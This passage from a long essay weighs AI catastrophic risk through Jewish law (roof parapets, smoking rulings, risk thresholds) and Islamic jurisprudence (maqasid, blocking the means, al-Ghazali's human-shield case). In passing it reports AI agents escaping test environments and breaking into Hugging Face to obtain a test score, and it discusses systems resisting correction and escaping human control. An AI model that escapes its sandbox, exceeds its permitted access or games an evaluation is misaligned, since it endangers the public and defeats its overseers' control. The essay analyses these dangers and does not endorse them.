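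The rabbis limited dominion over animals too. According to the Talmud (Sanhedrin 59b), Adam could put animals to work but could not eat them, and God permitted meat only after the Flood. Abraham Isaac Kook (1865–1935), the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Mandatory Palestine, inferred that God never meant dominion to be the rule of a tyrant who satisfies his own whims. Yeshivat Har Etzion adds the example of Noah, who used his skill to save the animals and, in the midrash, hardly slept for a year because he had to feed them.

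In the second half of his essay, Soloveitchik adds a different kind of limit. Sixteenth-century kabbalists taught that God made room for a finite world by withdrawing. Soloveitchik argues that if people should imitate God, they must sometimes withdraw too. "Man must not always be victor," he writes, and he thinks modern people are frustrated because they cannot accept defeat. This duty does not depend on a forecast of harm, so a person who follows it might give up a perfectly safe project. It can support restraint in AI, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

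The Qur'an describes human responsibility as a trust (33:72). God offered it to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which were afraid and refused it. Man accepted it, and the verse describes him as unjust and ignorant. Commentators mostly identified the trust with the duties that God imposes. In a report from Ibn 'Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, Adam accepted the trust and broke it the same day. Iqbal took the trust to be free personality, which human beings accepted at their own peril.

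Another verse, 30:41, blames people's own deeds for corruption on land and sea. Early commentators took this corruption to mean drought and failed harvests, and many modern ones take it to mean pollution. God lets people taste "some" of what they have done so that they may turn back. This harm leaves survivors who can learn from it, so the verse fits a string of AI accidents much better than a final catastrophe.

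Seyyed Hossein Nasr, an Iranian-born philosopher who has written on nature and religion since the 1960s, accepts that human beings are God's vicegerents but says they are first his servants. He considers a vicegerent who forgets that he is a servant the most dangerous creature on earth. He blames modern science for treating nature as mere material, and because he thinks the damage follows from this outlook, he doesn't expect better engineering to cure it. Shlomo Wolbe (1914–2005), an Orthodox teacher of ethics, took a similar view of the human foothold on the Moon, an achievement that Soloveitchik's principles would support. In a passage translated in Sefaria's *Rav Shlomo Wolbe on Human Greatness*, he wrote that civilisation enlarges the world but diminishes the human being.

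Nasr's and Wolbe's objections would apply to an obedient AI as much as to a rebellious one. Someone who fears loss of control can share their unease, but would need a separate argument that the machines are likely to escape human control.

### How writers on AI use these texts

Abdelnour (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* that vicegerency obliges people to develop and nurture creation as well as protect it from harm. He is a theologian at al-Azhar University and the Oxford Centre for Muslim-Christian Studies, and he presents AI as a continuation of the work of Ibn Sina and al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician whose name gave us the word "algorithm". Al-Khwarizmi developed his algebra partly to divide inheritances as the Qur'an requires. Abdelnour contrasts him with Robert Oppenheimer, who built the atomic bomb under military pressure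 and was haunted by it. Abdelnour argues that Muslims should be able to say "yes, but" to AI and should give its benefits at least as much attention as its risks.

Abdelnour's contrast is about motive, but algebra and AI also differ in how easily they can be checked. Anyone could check one of al-Khwarizmi's divisions by hand, while developers cannot inspect a large model in that way. Abdelnour's remedy begins with the intentions of individual users, who should ask what AI is doing to their hearts. That may well protect people from dependence, which is a passive way of losing control, but a user's sincerity has no effect on what a model learned in training. He also translates the Qur'an's *khala'if* in 6:165 as "successors/stewards", which joins two meanings that the early commentators kept apart, and his argument for development depends on "stewards".

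He summarises the more radical position of Yusuf Çelik, who expects AI to surpass human beings in intelligence and power. Following Ibn al-'Arabi, Çelik holds that humans are distinctive in their ability to answer God's love through vulnerability, moral struggle and mercy. This removes a difficulty that Abduh and Iqbal left. If Adam's knowledge qualified him to be *khalifa*, a machine that knows far more would seem to have a better claim, but on Çelik's view it has none. The machine could still take power without a valid claim, so his answer protects human dignity but leaves the third step unchanged.

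AbuTaleb and colleagues describe AI engineering as vicegerency. They cite the Prophet's saying that each person is a shepherd who answers for his flock, and add that developers are now shepherds to billions. If AI's environmental harms outweigh its benefits, they say, Muslims may have to abstain from it. Yet they also make the strongest call to build among these Muslim writers. They want Muslim societies to build their own data centres and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Their argument rests on sovereignty rather than mastery of nature. They say that a few mostly American companies control this infrastructure, and that depending on those companies would be a new form of colonialism.

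Neither Abdelnour nor AbuTaleb and colleagues cite vicegerency as a reason to speed up AI. Soloveitchik's praise of conquest and Rida's duty to arm would support that argument better than anything these writers say about AI, though Soloveitchik required that the means be moral and Rida meant the arms for defense.

### Mastering things and making a master

The grants of dominion are wide enough to include AI as a product. Saadya's catalogue includes machines, and the minerals and electricity used in a data centre are plainly among the things of the earth. But God grants humans rule in these verses, and a system that escaped their control would take that rule away.

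Rashi saw that the grant of dominion could be reversed. In his comment on Genesis 1:26, translated in Sefaria's *Some Jewish Texts on Gen 1:26-30*, he notes that the Hebrew for "they shall rule" also suggests descending. If human beings are worthy, they rule the animals, and if they are unworthy, they sink lower and "the beast will rule over" them. Nobody can sensibly cite this verse as permission to build something that would rule over us, because Rashi treats such a reversal as a punishment. He makes the reversal depend on merit rather than engineering, so a devout developer might conclude that good conduct will keep his machines obedient. But good conduct excludes taking reckless chances with other people's lives.

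One example is the serpent in Genesis, which falls under Adam's rule because it is an animal, yet defeats the couple merely by talking to them. On the same page of the Talmud as the discussion of Adam's diet, Rabbi Simeon ben Menasya mourns the serpent as a great servant lost to the world. If God had not cursed it, he says, every Jew would have had two good snakes to send north and south for jewels. He does not ask whether such servants would have been safe to keep.

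A builder can reply that people have always had to try things before they could control them. Sailors drowned before anyone built a reliable galley, and the first riders presumably fell off their horses. If dominion covered only what people had already mastered, nobody could ever have used it. The reply is right that dominion permits some risk, but it doesn't establish how much, and its examples are of risks that left other people alive to try again.

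Both traditions also make a bolder reply available. God himself created beings who could disobey him, over the objections of the angels. In the Qur'an the angels foresee bloodshed, and in a midrash that Soloveitchik quotes, Truth asks God not to create man because man is "all lies". A developer who believes that people should imitate God might claim the same freedom to go ahead despite the warnings. But in the Qur'an God answers the angels that he knows what they do not. Developers cannot give that answer, since they cannot explain how their own models work, and they have no assurance that their creations will remain in their power.

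The law of agency suggests a further restriction for those who read *khalifa* as deputy. The Majalla bars an agent from appointing another in his place without the principal's permission. Using a tool is not appointing an agent, so a deputy of God may use AI as he uses a plough. Handing decisions about war or government to a system that nobody can overrule is much more like passing on the office, so on this reasoning it would exceed a deputy's powers even if the system governed well.

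## Danger and accepted risk in Jewish law

The grant of dominion allows people to take some risks but does not specify how much risk is too much. Rabbis have ruled on that question for centuries, in cases about flat roofs, snake venom, sea voyages and cigarettes. Under some of their rules, even a remote threat to life is a reason to act, while others allow people to continue a dangerous practice because it is common.

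### Roofs, snakes and rubble

In Deuteronomy 22:8, God tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls and leaves the owner with blood on his house. *Selected Responsa* notes that the early rabbis extended this to other neglected safeguards, such as an uncovered well or a stumbling block in the road. Maimonides made the duty general. As translated in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem (1)*, he requires a person with a well in his courtyard to cover it or build a wall ten handbreadths high around it, and he says that anyone who leaves a deadly obstacle in place neglects one commandment and violates another.

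Maimonides permits roofs and wells but requires a barrier, which any builder knows how to put up. He requires it without asking how likely a fall is, and the duty applies before any guest has climbed onto the roof. By this rule, an AI company could build a powerful system if it had a working safeguard. If nobody yet knew how to make the safeguard, the company would be like a man who invites guests onto a roof that he cannot fence.

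Maimonides separately lists acts that the rabbis forbade because they endanger the person who does them. The rabbis forbade drinking from a river at night, because the drinker might swallow a leech, and drinking water that has stood uncovered, because a snake may have left venom in it. Maimonides writes that someone who says he will risk his life and that it is no concern of others deserves a flogging.

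The rabbis compare danger with ordinary prohibitions in the Talmudic tractate Hullin (9a–10a). In one case, a wolf carries off the intestines of a slaughtered animal and brings them back with holes in them. If the holes were there before the slaughter, the meat is not kosher, but Rav Huna assumes that the wolf made them. Rabbi Abba objects that a person who sees a bird pecking at a fig must worry that a snake has already bitten it there, even if nobody has seen a snake. Rav Huna answers that the fig is a matter of life and death and the meat is not. Rava wants one standard for both, but the discussion ends with the conclusion that the law is stricter about danger than about prohibitions.

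The duty to save life extends to doubtful cases. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, rescuers must dig even when they don't know whether anyone lies under the rubble or whether he is still alive (Yoma 83a). In most of halakha, people in doubt may rely on what is true in most cases, but rescuers may not. The Talmud (85b) derives this from Leviticus 18:5, according to which people are to live by the commandments. Tosafot, the medieval French and German glosses, conclude that keeping a commandment must never lead to a death. Joseph Teomim, an eighteenth-century authority known by the title of his book, *Peri Megadim*, required the rescue even when there are several reasons to doubt that there is a living victim.

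### Risks that everybody takes

The permissive rule rests on Psalm 116:6, "The Lord protects the simple". The rabbis of the Talmud quote it when they decline to stop people from ignoring a danger. They thought that Mars made Friday a bad day for letting blood, but they quoted the verse because many people habitually ignored this (Shabbat 129b). They say the same about circumcising a baby on a cloudy day (Yevamot 72a). Jachter (2014), in *The Prohibition to Smoke*, takes the rule to mean that halakha lets reasonable members of society decide which risks are tolerable. He cites a twentieth-century responsum that permits travel by car and aeroplane on this ground.

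The rule may mean that a widespread habit shows there is no real danger, or that the danger remains and people are allowed to accept it. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem (2)* traces the disagreement to a passage about women for whom pregnancy would be dangerous (Ketubbot 39a). The Sages say that such a woman has relations in the normal way and heaven will have mercy. Some medieval scholars understood Rashi to mean that the Sages forbade her to use contraception, which makes sense only if the danger is gone. The Ritva, a fourteenth-century Spanish commentator, objected that the law would hardly put a woman in danger. In his view she may either take the risk or protect herself.

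Har Etzion's lecturer resolves several difficulties by distinguishing the level of risk that justifies breaking the Sabbath from the level that a person must avoid. Teomim was certain that even a doubly doubtful danger to life overrides the Sabbath, but he left open whether a person may enter such a danger. The first threshold may therefore be lower than the second. If so, the fact that rescuers would break the Sabbath for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life does not mean that people must avoid every activity with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

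### Hunters and sailors

In Sefaria's translation, Ezekiel Landau (1713–1793), the rabbi of Prague, argues that a Jew who hunts for pleasure breaks the command to take great care of himself, because he goes among packs of wild animals. Even Esau, the most expert hunter in the Bible, said that he was about to die, which Landau takes to mean that he risked his life daily. But Landau allows a poor man to hunt for a living, just as merchants may cross the sea. According to the Talmud, a labourer climbs a ramp, hangs from a tree and risks death for his wages (Bava Metzia 112a).

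Jacob Ettlinger (1798–1871), a German authority, considered journeys by sea and through the desert. He held that a person may never enter a danger that is already present, but may risk one that could arise later if most such journeys end safely. Chaim Ozer Grodzinski (1863–1940) of Vilna set a much lower limit on acceptable risk. He seems to have held that "the Lord protects the simple" applies only when the danger is minimal and ends in disaster in a small minority of cases.

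Abraham Isaac Kook told his son that a pleasure trip with even a remote danger is not proper. Moshe Feinstein (1895–1986) of New York, the most influential Orthodox authority in America, permitted a journey with a very remote danger even for enjoyment. His leniency about small risks also influenced his rulings on smoking.

### How evidence changed the rulings on smoking

Feinstein first ruled on smoking within months of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report. He wrote that people should preferably not smoke, but that he could not call it forbidden. According to *Smoking and Halacha* (Spitz 2024), he reasoned that the rule "the Lord protects the simple" applied because many people smoke, and that many great rabbis had smoked. He returned to the subject in 1981. The Union for Traditional Judaism reports that in his view the rule applies only if an act involves no more than a possible danger and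 most people are willing to take the risk. He thought smoking met both conditions because the chance of falling ill was exceedingly small.

Accounts of the 1981 responsum differ. Jachter reads it as forbidding anyone to start smoking, while the Schlesinger Institute's *Rabbis Condemn Smoking* describes Feinstein as discouraging new smokers but insisting that halakha could not support a ban.

Eliezer Waldenberg (1915–2006), a Jerusalem rabbinical judge who wrote widely on medicine, ruled that smoking is forbidden. He distinguished habits that Maimonides tells people to avoid because they weaken the body, such as eating fattening food, from acts that Maimonides prohibits outright because they are far more dangerous. According to *Ecology as a Mitzvah*, he accepted the doctors' findings and called smoking the number one killer of humanity. He and Feinstein disagreed partly about law, since Feinstein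 let popular habit excuse a known risk, and partly about the size of the danger, which Feinstein badly underestimated.

Other authorities became stricter about smoking. Ovadia Yosef, a former Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel, wrote in 1983 that it is preferable not to smoke, and in 1998 that it is completely prohibited. Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, the leading Haredi authority in Israel, took a more lenient position in 1981, but in 2000 signed a letter obliging smokers to make every effort to stop. *The Use of Tobacco*, a responsum from before the medical consensus, made its answer depend on how convinced doctors became. Rabbis in this dispute generally treated the size of the danger as a question for medicine, and most changed their rulings when the medical evidence changed.

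Asher Weiss, whom Navon cites for the view that a thing's origin is irrelevant to what it is, holds the unusual position that smoking one cigarette is not strictly forbidden but becoming addicted is. He concludes that people should not start, since most smokers become addicted and find it very hard to quit. He judges the first act by whether people can stop what it begins, and the same test can be applied to a company that starts training a system it may be unable to stop.

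### A danger "before us"

Landau also wrote the best-known responsum on how immediate a danger must be to override a prohibition. A man in London had died after an operation for a bladder stone, and doctors wanted to open the body to learn how to operate better. Landau agreed that saving a life overrides the prohibition on dishonouring the dead, but only if there is a patient "before us". If unknown future patients were enough, he argued, people would be allowed to prepare medicines and surgical instruments every Sabbath in case someone fell ill.

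Abraham Isaiah Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish, softened this requirement. In his view the patient need not be in the room, because during an epidemic the danger is already present for everyone. But he excluded dangers that do not yet exist, and added that people are poor judges of the distant future, so what they think is a rescue sometimes does harm.

Halakha still considers the future despite this requirement. Green (2025), writing about the Israeli debate over hostages, argues this with two examples. Rescuers who have finished their work on the Sabbath may travel home, although nobody is in danger then, because otherwise they might not go out the next time. And if raiders approach a border town only to take straw and chaff, the townspeople may take up arms on the Sabbath, because once the town falls the rest of the country is easy to conquer.

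The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the raid on the border town in that the agents were seeking only a test score. But no AI system has yet conquered anything, whereas the townspeople know who the raiders are and what they do to conquered towns.

People who want to restrain AI mostly don't need this argument. The rule about a danger "before us" determines when someone may break another commandment to save a life. No commandment obliges anyone to build highly capable AI, so a company that holds back breaks none. The duty to build a parapet applies even when no one is on the roof. Landau's requirement would rule out, for instance, working through the Sabbath on AI safety research to avert a disaster that might come in ten years.

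The requirement also limits a developer's argument that AI will cure diseases and that delay will lead to deaths. People with those diseases are "before us", but a general research programme is not treatment for them, any more than the London autopsy was. A developer whose system was ready to treat a particular patient would have a much stronger case, although saving that patient would not entitle the developer to endanger everyone else.

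### Ten per cent, one per cent, one in a thousand

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman also thinks companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

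Suppose a company is about to train a new system, and well-informed people put the chance that it will kill everyone at 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The halakhic rules give the following answers.

| Rule | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove whatever could kill (Maimonides) | No training without a safeguard | No training without a safeguard | No training without a safeguard |
| Enter only minimal danger (Grodzinski) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
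| Later danger, if most cases end safely (Ettlinger) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Small risks that most people accept (Feinstein) | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Permitted only if most people accept it |
| Risk for a livelihood (Landau) | Only the worker's own life | Only the worker's own life | Only the worker's own life |

Jacob of Karlin, a nineteenth-century authority, held that when a defect turns up in about one case in ten, people must check for it before eating the meat, although most of the meat is sound. If the law is stricter about danger than about food, a one-in-ten chance of death must call for at least as much care.

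Grodzinski gave no number for his rule, but Jachter thinks it permits air travel. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day. If 0.1% of them crashed, there would be a hundred crashes daily, and nobody would call the danger of flying minimal. So the rule probably excludes even the smallest of the three figures, though a rabbi who considered 0.1% a small minority could disagree.

Ettlinger's rule permits all three, and would permit a 40% chance as well, since most cases would still end safely. But he was writing about travellers, who put only their own ship at risk. His distinction between present and later danger also fits AI training badly. While a company is preparing to train the system, the danger is still in the future, so his rule allows the company to proceed. Once the system resists correction, the danger is present and the rule forbids any further exposure, but by then the company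 may be unable to stop the system.

The catastrophic-risk argument is also a chain of doubts. If there is one chance in ten that a system has the wrong goals, one in ten that people then lose control of it, and one in ten that the harm then reaches everyone, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.1%. Teomim could not decide whether a person may go ahead in a case of this kind.

None of these tests depends on how many people might die. Rabbis do not usually calculate expected deaths, such as eight million from a 0.1% risk to a world population of about eight billion, and many would resist putting lives into a sum. But they do give extra weight to danger that threatens the public. In Shabbat 42a, Samuel allows people to put out a piece of glowing metal in the street on the Sabbath to keep it from injuring passers-by, and some medieval authorities inferred that harm to the many counts as danger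 to life.

Small risks also add up when they are repeated. Ten decisions that each carry a 1% chance of disaster carry a combined chance of about 9.6%, and a hundred decisions at 0.1% carry about 9.5%. A rabbi who judged each training run alone could approve every one and so permit the roughly 10% risk that he would have refused at the start. Weiss's approach to smoking avoids this, because he considers the habit as well as the single cigarette.

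Taken literally, Altman's standard is stricter than any of these rules, since nobody can prove that the risk is zero. His practical test is closer to that of Maimonides, who also starts with the safeguard rather than an estimate of how likely harm is.

### Risk to other people

The labourer in the tree and the poor hunter endanger themselves. The Har Etzion lecturer offers one explanation of Maimonides' two lists, that biblical law forbids endangering others while only rabbinic law forbids endangering oneself. Feinstein also distinguished risk to oneself from risk to others. He would not forbid a man to smoke, but he forbade smoking in yeshivas, the academies of Talmud study, where other people had to breathe the smoke. According to the Reform movement's CCAR, he did not rely on the medical findings in forbidding it there.

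In the Talmud, "the Lord protects the simple" also covers risks that people impose on others. One case is circumcision on a cloudy day, which endangers the baby. Another is sexual relations on the ninetieth day of pregnancy, which the rabbis thought might kill the foetus (Niddah 31a). Halakha also permits driving, although it endangers pedestrians.

People in these cases have a choice about the risk, but refusing to use AI would not protect anyone from an AI system that killed everyone. The parents are responsible for the child, and the Ritva says that parents who prefer to wait for clear weather do well. David ibn Zimra, a sixteenth-century authority in Egypt, says that anyone may decline to rely on the verse, since a person may fear that he does not deserve heaven's mercy. Most pedestrians also ride in cars and benefit from them, and those who dislike the risk can at least avoid busy roads.

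Feinstein requires that most people accept the risk, so the willingness of a company's staff cannot meet his condition. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but this does not show that they accept a risk of extinction, because their choice to use one has almost no effect on how much danger they face.

### A danger with no history

The Talmud describes a habitual risk as one on which "many have trodden", which is not true of the risk from artificial agents. If Rashi's critics read him correctly, the public's habit is evidence that a risk is small. On that reading, the danger of letting blood on Fridays cannot have been serious, because people did it for generations and mostly survived. A nineteenth-century responsum quoted by Har Etzion's lecturer gives the reason as "we haven't heard of injury". But if a danger would kill everyone the first time it occurred, nobody would be left to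 report it, so the absence of reports is poor evidence of safety.

The Ritva's reading does not help a developer either, since in his view the danger is real and people may enter it only because the public habitually does.

The builder's reply that people must try things before they can control them has some support in Jewish law, because some rabbis hesitate to prohibit a new product while its dangers are uncertain. One letter in *Letters to the Editor* calls electronic cigarettes inadvisable, even from a halakhic perspective, but considers it "somewhat premature" to prohibit them based on the medical knowledge at the time.

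This is reasonable for vaping, because rabbis can forbid it later if it proves deadly, as they did with cigarettes. Evidence from decades of illness and death among smokers persuaded Yosef and Elyashiv. At the fourth step of the catastrophic-risk argument, rabbis would have no chance to rule again, so waiting for the same kind of proof would itself decide the question.

### Hollander and the charge of speculation

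In November 2026 Rabbi Max Hollander complained in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (Hollander, 2026) that Jews talk about AI mostly in terms of what it means to be human and how institutions can use it. He wanted them to ask what responsibility they have for making the technology safe. He placed AI safety beside the civil rights movement and the climate crisis as causes that affect all humanity, and he pointed to the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

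His description of the conversation is fair. Jewish Insider lists questions such as whether rabbis may write sermons with AI and whether a chatbot can be a study partner. According to The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI*, even the Haredi rabbis who met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 to plan a communal fast against AI were worried about the loss of toil in Torah study, and other Haredi leaders were worried about access to impurity.

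Halakha gives Hollander's appeal limited support. The duty Maimonides describes falls first on the owner of the hazard, such as a well, and most Jewish communities do not own AI laboratories. Their duty would have to come from Leviticus 19:16, which forbids standing by while a neighbour's blood is shed. The Talmud applies that verse to someone who sees a person drowning or under attack, and requires him to hire help if he cannot manage the rescue alone (Sanhedrin 73a). Spending money and political effort on AI safety would be a natural extension, provided that one thinks the danger is near enough to recognise.

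Sceptics doubt that it is close enough, though this doubt is easier to find among columnists than in responsa. Jewish Journal's *What Can AI Do for Us?* regrets the attention given to "apocalyptic predictions and distant scenarios" and favours discussing how AI can open old texts to new readers. It does not argue that the predictions are wrong. At a meeting of Jewish donors in September, Andrés Spokoiny, head of the Jewish Funders Network, recommended "responsibility" as a third way between naive optimism and catastrophism, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *In JFN panel, Jewish tech thinkers warn funders can't afford to keep*. That recommendation leaves open what a responsible person should do about a 1% risk.

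A halakhist could build a stronger objection from Cross-Currents' *Asking “What If” Destroys Halacha*, which is not about AI. It rejects the argument that one should follow a strict minority opinion to be safe. By that reasoning, rabbis could never rule against a lone dissenter. They would have to tell a childless couple to avoid IVF because one eminent rabbi considered it incest, and they could not ignore the practices that the medieval pietist Judah he-Hasid called dangerous.

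Most of these examples are doubts about what the law is, and rabbis have the authority to settle those. Whether an AI system can escape control is a doubt about a fact, and in Hullin the rabbis apply their stricter standard to doubts of this kind. The dangers Judah he-Hasid warned of are a better parallel, but people have ignored them for centuries without visible harm. Joseph Rosen, the Rogatchover, who denied human status to beings made by miracle, offers a compromise for dangers that only some people fear. The frightened person may break the Sabbath to protect himself, but others may not break it for him.

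By analogy, someone who fears AI could take precautions without obliging anyone else to do so. But personal precautions are useless against a danger that reaches everyone, so a rabbi would still have to decide whether the fear is justified. A general preference for safety or a dislike of apocalyptic talk cannot replace engineers' evidence on that question. Muslim jurists have graded such evidence in more detail than the rabbis, with named classes for certain, probable and merely imagined harm.

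## Weighing benefit and harm by the purposes of Islamic law

Muslim jurists grade a harm by how likely it is and by which of the purposes of Islamic law (*maqasid al-sharia*) it threatens. These purposes are classically the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Muslim writers on AI now cite them often. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) lists several studies on the subject, including one that recommends the purposes to developers as a moral guide. The same purposes can support either a ban or a permission, so the ruling depends heavily on the rules for applying them.

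### Five interests in three grades

Al-Ghazali, who denied that fire has any power to burn cotton, was also a leading jurist of the Shafi'i school. He gave the list of five its standard form in *al-Mustasfa*, his last major work on legal theory. Laludin and Ali (2006) quote his definition of benefit (*maslaha*) in *Al-Maslahah (Public Interest) with Special Reference to al-Imam al-Ghazali*. People ordinarily call something a benefit if it brings an advantage or removes a harm. Al-Ghazali calls something a benefit only if it preserves the five interests, and a harm if it undermines them. If the law used the ordinary meaning, Laludin and Ali explain, it would have to change with people's wishes.

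Al-Ghazali inferred the five purposes from many rulings. The law punishes murder to protect life, theft to protect property, and fornication to protect lineage. Because so many texts agree, he considered the purposes certain, even though a single hadith may be only probable.

He ranked benefits in three grades. Necessities (*daruriyyat*), which include the five interests, are what a society would collapse without. Needs (*hajiyyat*) remove hardship, as when the law lets a traveller shorten his prayers. Refinements (*tahsiniyyat*) concern manners and standing. His example is the rule that barred slaves from testifying because of their low status, so the customs of the time can strongly shape a refinement. Each grade also has supporting rules. For example, the law forbids even a sip of wine too small to intoxicate, because drinking a little leads to drinking a lot.

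The grade of a benefit determines how far a jurist may rely on it when no specific ruling supports it. In an earlier book, al-Ghazali allowed jurists to rely on needs as well as necessities, but in *al-Mustasfa* he generally allowed only necessities.

An AI system that killed everyone would destroy all five interests. A permanent loss of control that left people alive is harder to classify, because they might keep their faith, families and property under machines they could not overrule. Laludin and Ali point out that al-Ghazali did not require every benefit to fall under one of the five. Some modern scholars also add human dignity to the list. A jurist could therefore count such a loss of control as a harm, but would find it harder to rank preventing it as a necessity.

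### Maxims about harm

A hadith forbids causing harm or returning it (*la darar wa la dirar*). Jurists made it a maxim, and the Majalla lists it with several others. Under these maxims, people must remove harm, but not by causing an equal harm. They should bear a private harm to prevent a public one, and choose the lighter of two harms when one is unavoidable.

Article 30 adds that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefit. In *How the Principle of Maslaha Can Guide the Foreign Policy*, Hussain finds the same emphasis in al-Ghazali and in two Shi'i jurists, the sixteenth-century Shahid al-Thani and Ayatollah Khomeini.

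Taken alone, this maxim would forbid almost everything, since even surgery and ships do some harm. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam (d. 1262), a Shafi'i jurist who worked in Damascus and Cairo, held that people should secure the benefit and avoid the harm whenever they can do both. If they cannot, and the harm is greater, they must avoid it and give up the benefit. He cited Qur'an 2:219, according to which wine and gambling have some benefit but their sin is greater. If the benefit is greater, they should accept the harm to secure it. If the two are equal, a jurist may choose either or withhold judgement. So jurists cannot use the maxim to settle the case of AI until someone has estimated its benefits and harms.

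Imams in North America discussed this kind of weighing at a conference in August 2025. Their texts included *Weighing Between Evils and Goods* (2025), Hatem al-Haj's translation of a chapter by Ibn Taymiyya, the Damascus scholar who ruled on putting jinn to work. Ibn Taymiyya writes that a wise person can tell the better of two goods and the worse of two evils, not just good from evil. He cites Joseph, who took office under an unbelieving king of Egypt because he could do some good there. Someone who joins an AI company to make its systems safer could cite the same example, provided the work reduces the danger.

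### Four degrees of likelihood

Blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i'*) is the practice of forbidding an otherwise permitted act because it leads to harm. Its standard proof text is Qur'an 6:108, which forbids insulting other people's idols because their worshippers might insult God in return. The Maliki school uses the doctrine most. Al-Shatibi (d. 1388), a Maliki jurist in Granada, sorted such acts by how likely they are to cause harm.

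| Likelihood of harm | Al-Shatibi's example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Digging a pit in the dark behind a house door, where whoever enters will fall | Forbidden |
| Predominant | Selling weapons to an enemy in wartime, or grapes to a winemaker | Forbidden |
| Frequent but not predominant | Credit sales that people often use to disguise loans at interest | Disputed: Malik forbids them, al-Shafi'i permits them |
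| Rare | Digging a well where people seldom fall, or eating food that seldom makes anyone ill | Permitted |

He treats a predominant probability as equivalent to certainty for practical purposes. He disregards rare harms because no useful act is wholly free of harm, and the law is based on what predominates.

Under these classes, a 1% chance that a new AI system will kill everyone is rare, and a 10% chance is at most frequent. Al-Shafi'i would permit the system in both cases, and Malik would forbid it only in the second. But the classes are based on how often a harm occurs, on the assumption that its size is ordinary. Al-Shatibi's reason for ignoring rare harms, that the benefit predominates, does not apply to a harm this large. A food that makes one diner in a thousand ill still feeds the other 999, whereas a system that killed everyone would leave nobody to enjoy its benefits.

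They work better for the smaller harms that AI has already done. OpenAI's agents had been getting out of their test environments for weeks before they reached Hugging Face, so by July 2026 such escapes were at least frequent. A Maliki jurist with no opinion on human extinction could still forbid a company to run such agents with reduced safeguards.

Ibn Hazm of Cordoba (d. 1064), who accepted only the plain sense of the texts, rejected the doctrine because it forbids on suspicion what God has permitted. He wrote that the same reasoning would require people to cut down vines for fear of wine and castrate men for fear of fornication. Al-Shatibi's classes answer part of this objection, since growing vines rarely leads to drunkenness, unlike selling grapes to a winemaker, but they don't answer the claim that conjecture should never create a prohibition.

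### The human shield and the lifeboat

In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali asks what a Muslim army should do when an enemy advances behind Muslim captives. Shooting will kill innocent people, but holding fire will let the enemy overrun the Muslim lands and kill everyone, including the captives. No text permits killing an innocent Muslim, but he lets the soldiers shoot because the captives will die either way and the law clearly aims to minimize killing.

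He allows this only because the threat is necessary, certain and universal, and he explains each condition with a case that fails it. The army may not shoot at an enemy sheltering in a fortress behind a Muslim captive, because it can do without the fortress. It also may not shoot if the soldiers only suspect that the enemy would win.

The third case is a ship that will sink unless its passengers throw one person overboard. Al-Ghazali forbids this because the passengers are a limited number of people, not the whole community, and because they would have to choose the victim by drawing lots, which the law does not allow for this purpose. For the same reasons, he forbids starving men to draw lots and eat the loser. He thinks saving nine people does not justify killing a tenth. In his view, the survival of the whole community justifies the shooting, and it also matters that the captives are already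 marked for death, whereas any of the passengers might live.

He relaxes one condition slightly, accepting a probability close to certainty if the danger is grave and threatens everyone. Other jurists require less. Many Hanafis let the army shoot as long as it aims at the enemy and not at the captives.

An AI catastrophe of the kind in the fourth step meets the condition of universality more fully than al-Ghazali's own case, because his concerned the Muslim community and the machines would threaten all of humanity. It also threatens necessities, though a particular response is necessary only if nothing milder would work. But it does not meet the condition of certainty. The October 2026 review of the evidence on loss of control called its plausibility weak, and even someone who put the chance of disaster at 10% would be far from certain. A Muslim who accepts al-Ghazali's conditions therefore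 cannot kill innocent people to prevent the disaster, for instance by bombing a data centre with its staff inside.

The conditions are just as hard to meet for a developer who says he must build a dangerous system because a rival will otherwise build a worse one. He doesn't intend anyone's death, so his case differs from the soldiers'. But to claim that necessity entitles him to endanger innocent people, he needs to be nearly certain that the rival would cause a disaster and that his own system would prevent it. A developer who points to the patients AI might cure is closer to the ship's passengers, because the patients, however numerous, are not the whole community.

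### Which precautions need certainty

Al-Ghazali demanded certainty because the soldiers were about to kill people who had done nothing wrong. He was less strict about money, and let the ruler tax the rich when the treasury was empty and an enemy might invade if the soldiers went home to earn a living. He was stricter about violence against individuals, and would not let a court beat a suspected thief into confessing, because the suspect might be innocent.

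Jurists rely on probability for ordinary precautions. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam observed that people pursue most of their interests, in this life and for the next, based on what seems likely. Merchants travel without knowing whether they will profit, and doctors treat patients without knowing whether they will recover.

The closest precedent for restricting a developer comes from Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school. He was unusually reluctant to limit what sane adults may do, and would not let a judge restrict even a man who was squandering his fortune. But he made an exception for the ignorant doctor, the irresponsible mufti and the bankrupt carrier who takes payment for animals he cannot supply, because they harm the public. The Majalla allows judges to stop an ignorant doctor from practising (Article 964). A judge can do this by proving that the doctor doesn't know his trade, without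 proving that his next patient will die.

By this standard, a government could require tests, licences or inspections, or suspend the training of a system whose makers cannot show that they can control it. Such measures restrict a permitted activity and cost money. Seizing a company's computers or reading its employees' messages would intrude further, so a jurist should ask for evidence against that company.

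The argument that people will die waiting for medicines that AI could discover is a fair objection to a long worldwide pause, but a weak one to requiring a test or a licence. The medicines are also uncertain, so anyone who dismisses the danger of AI as speculative should apply the same standard to its benefits.

### The Yaqeen Institute's method of balancing

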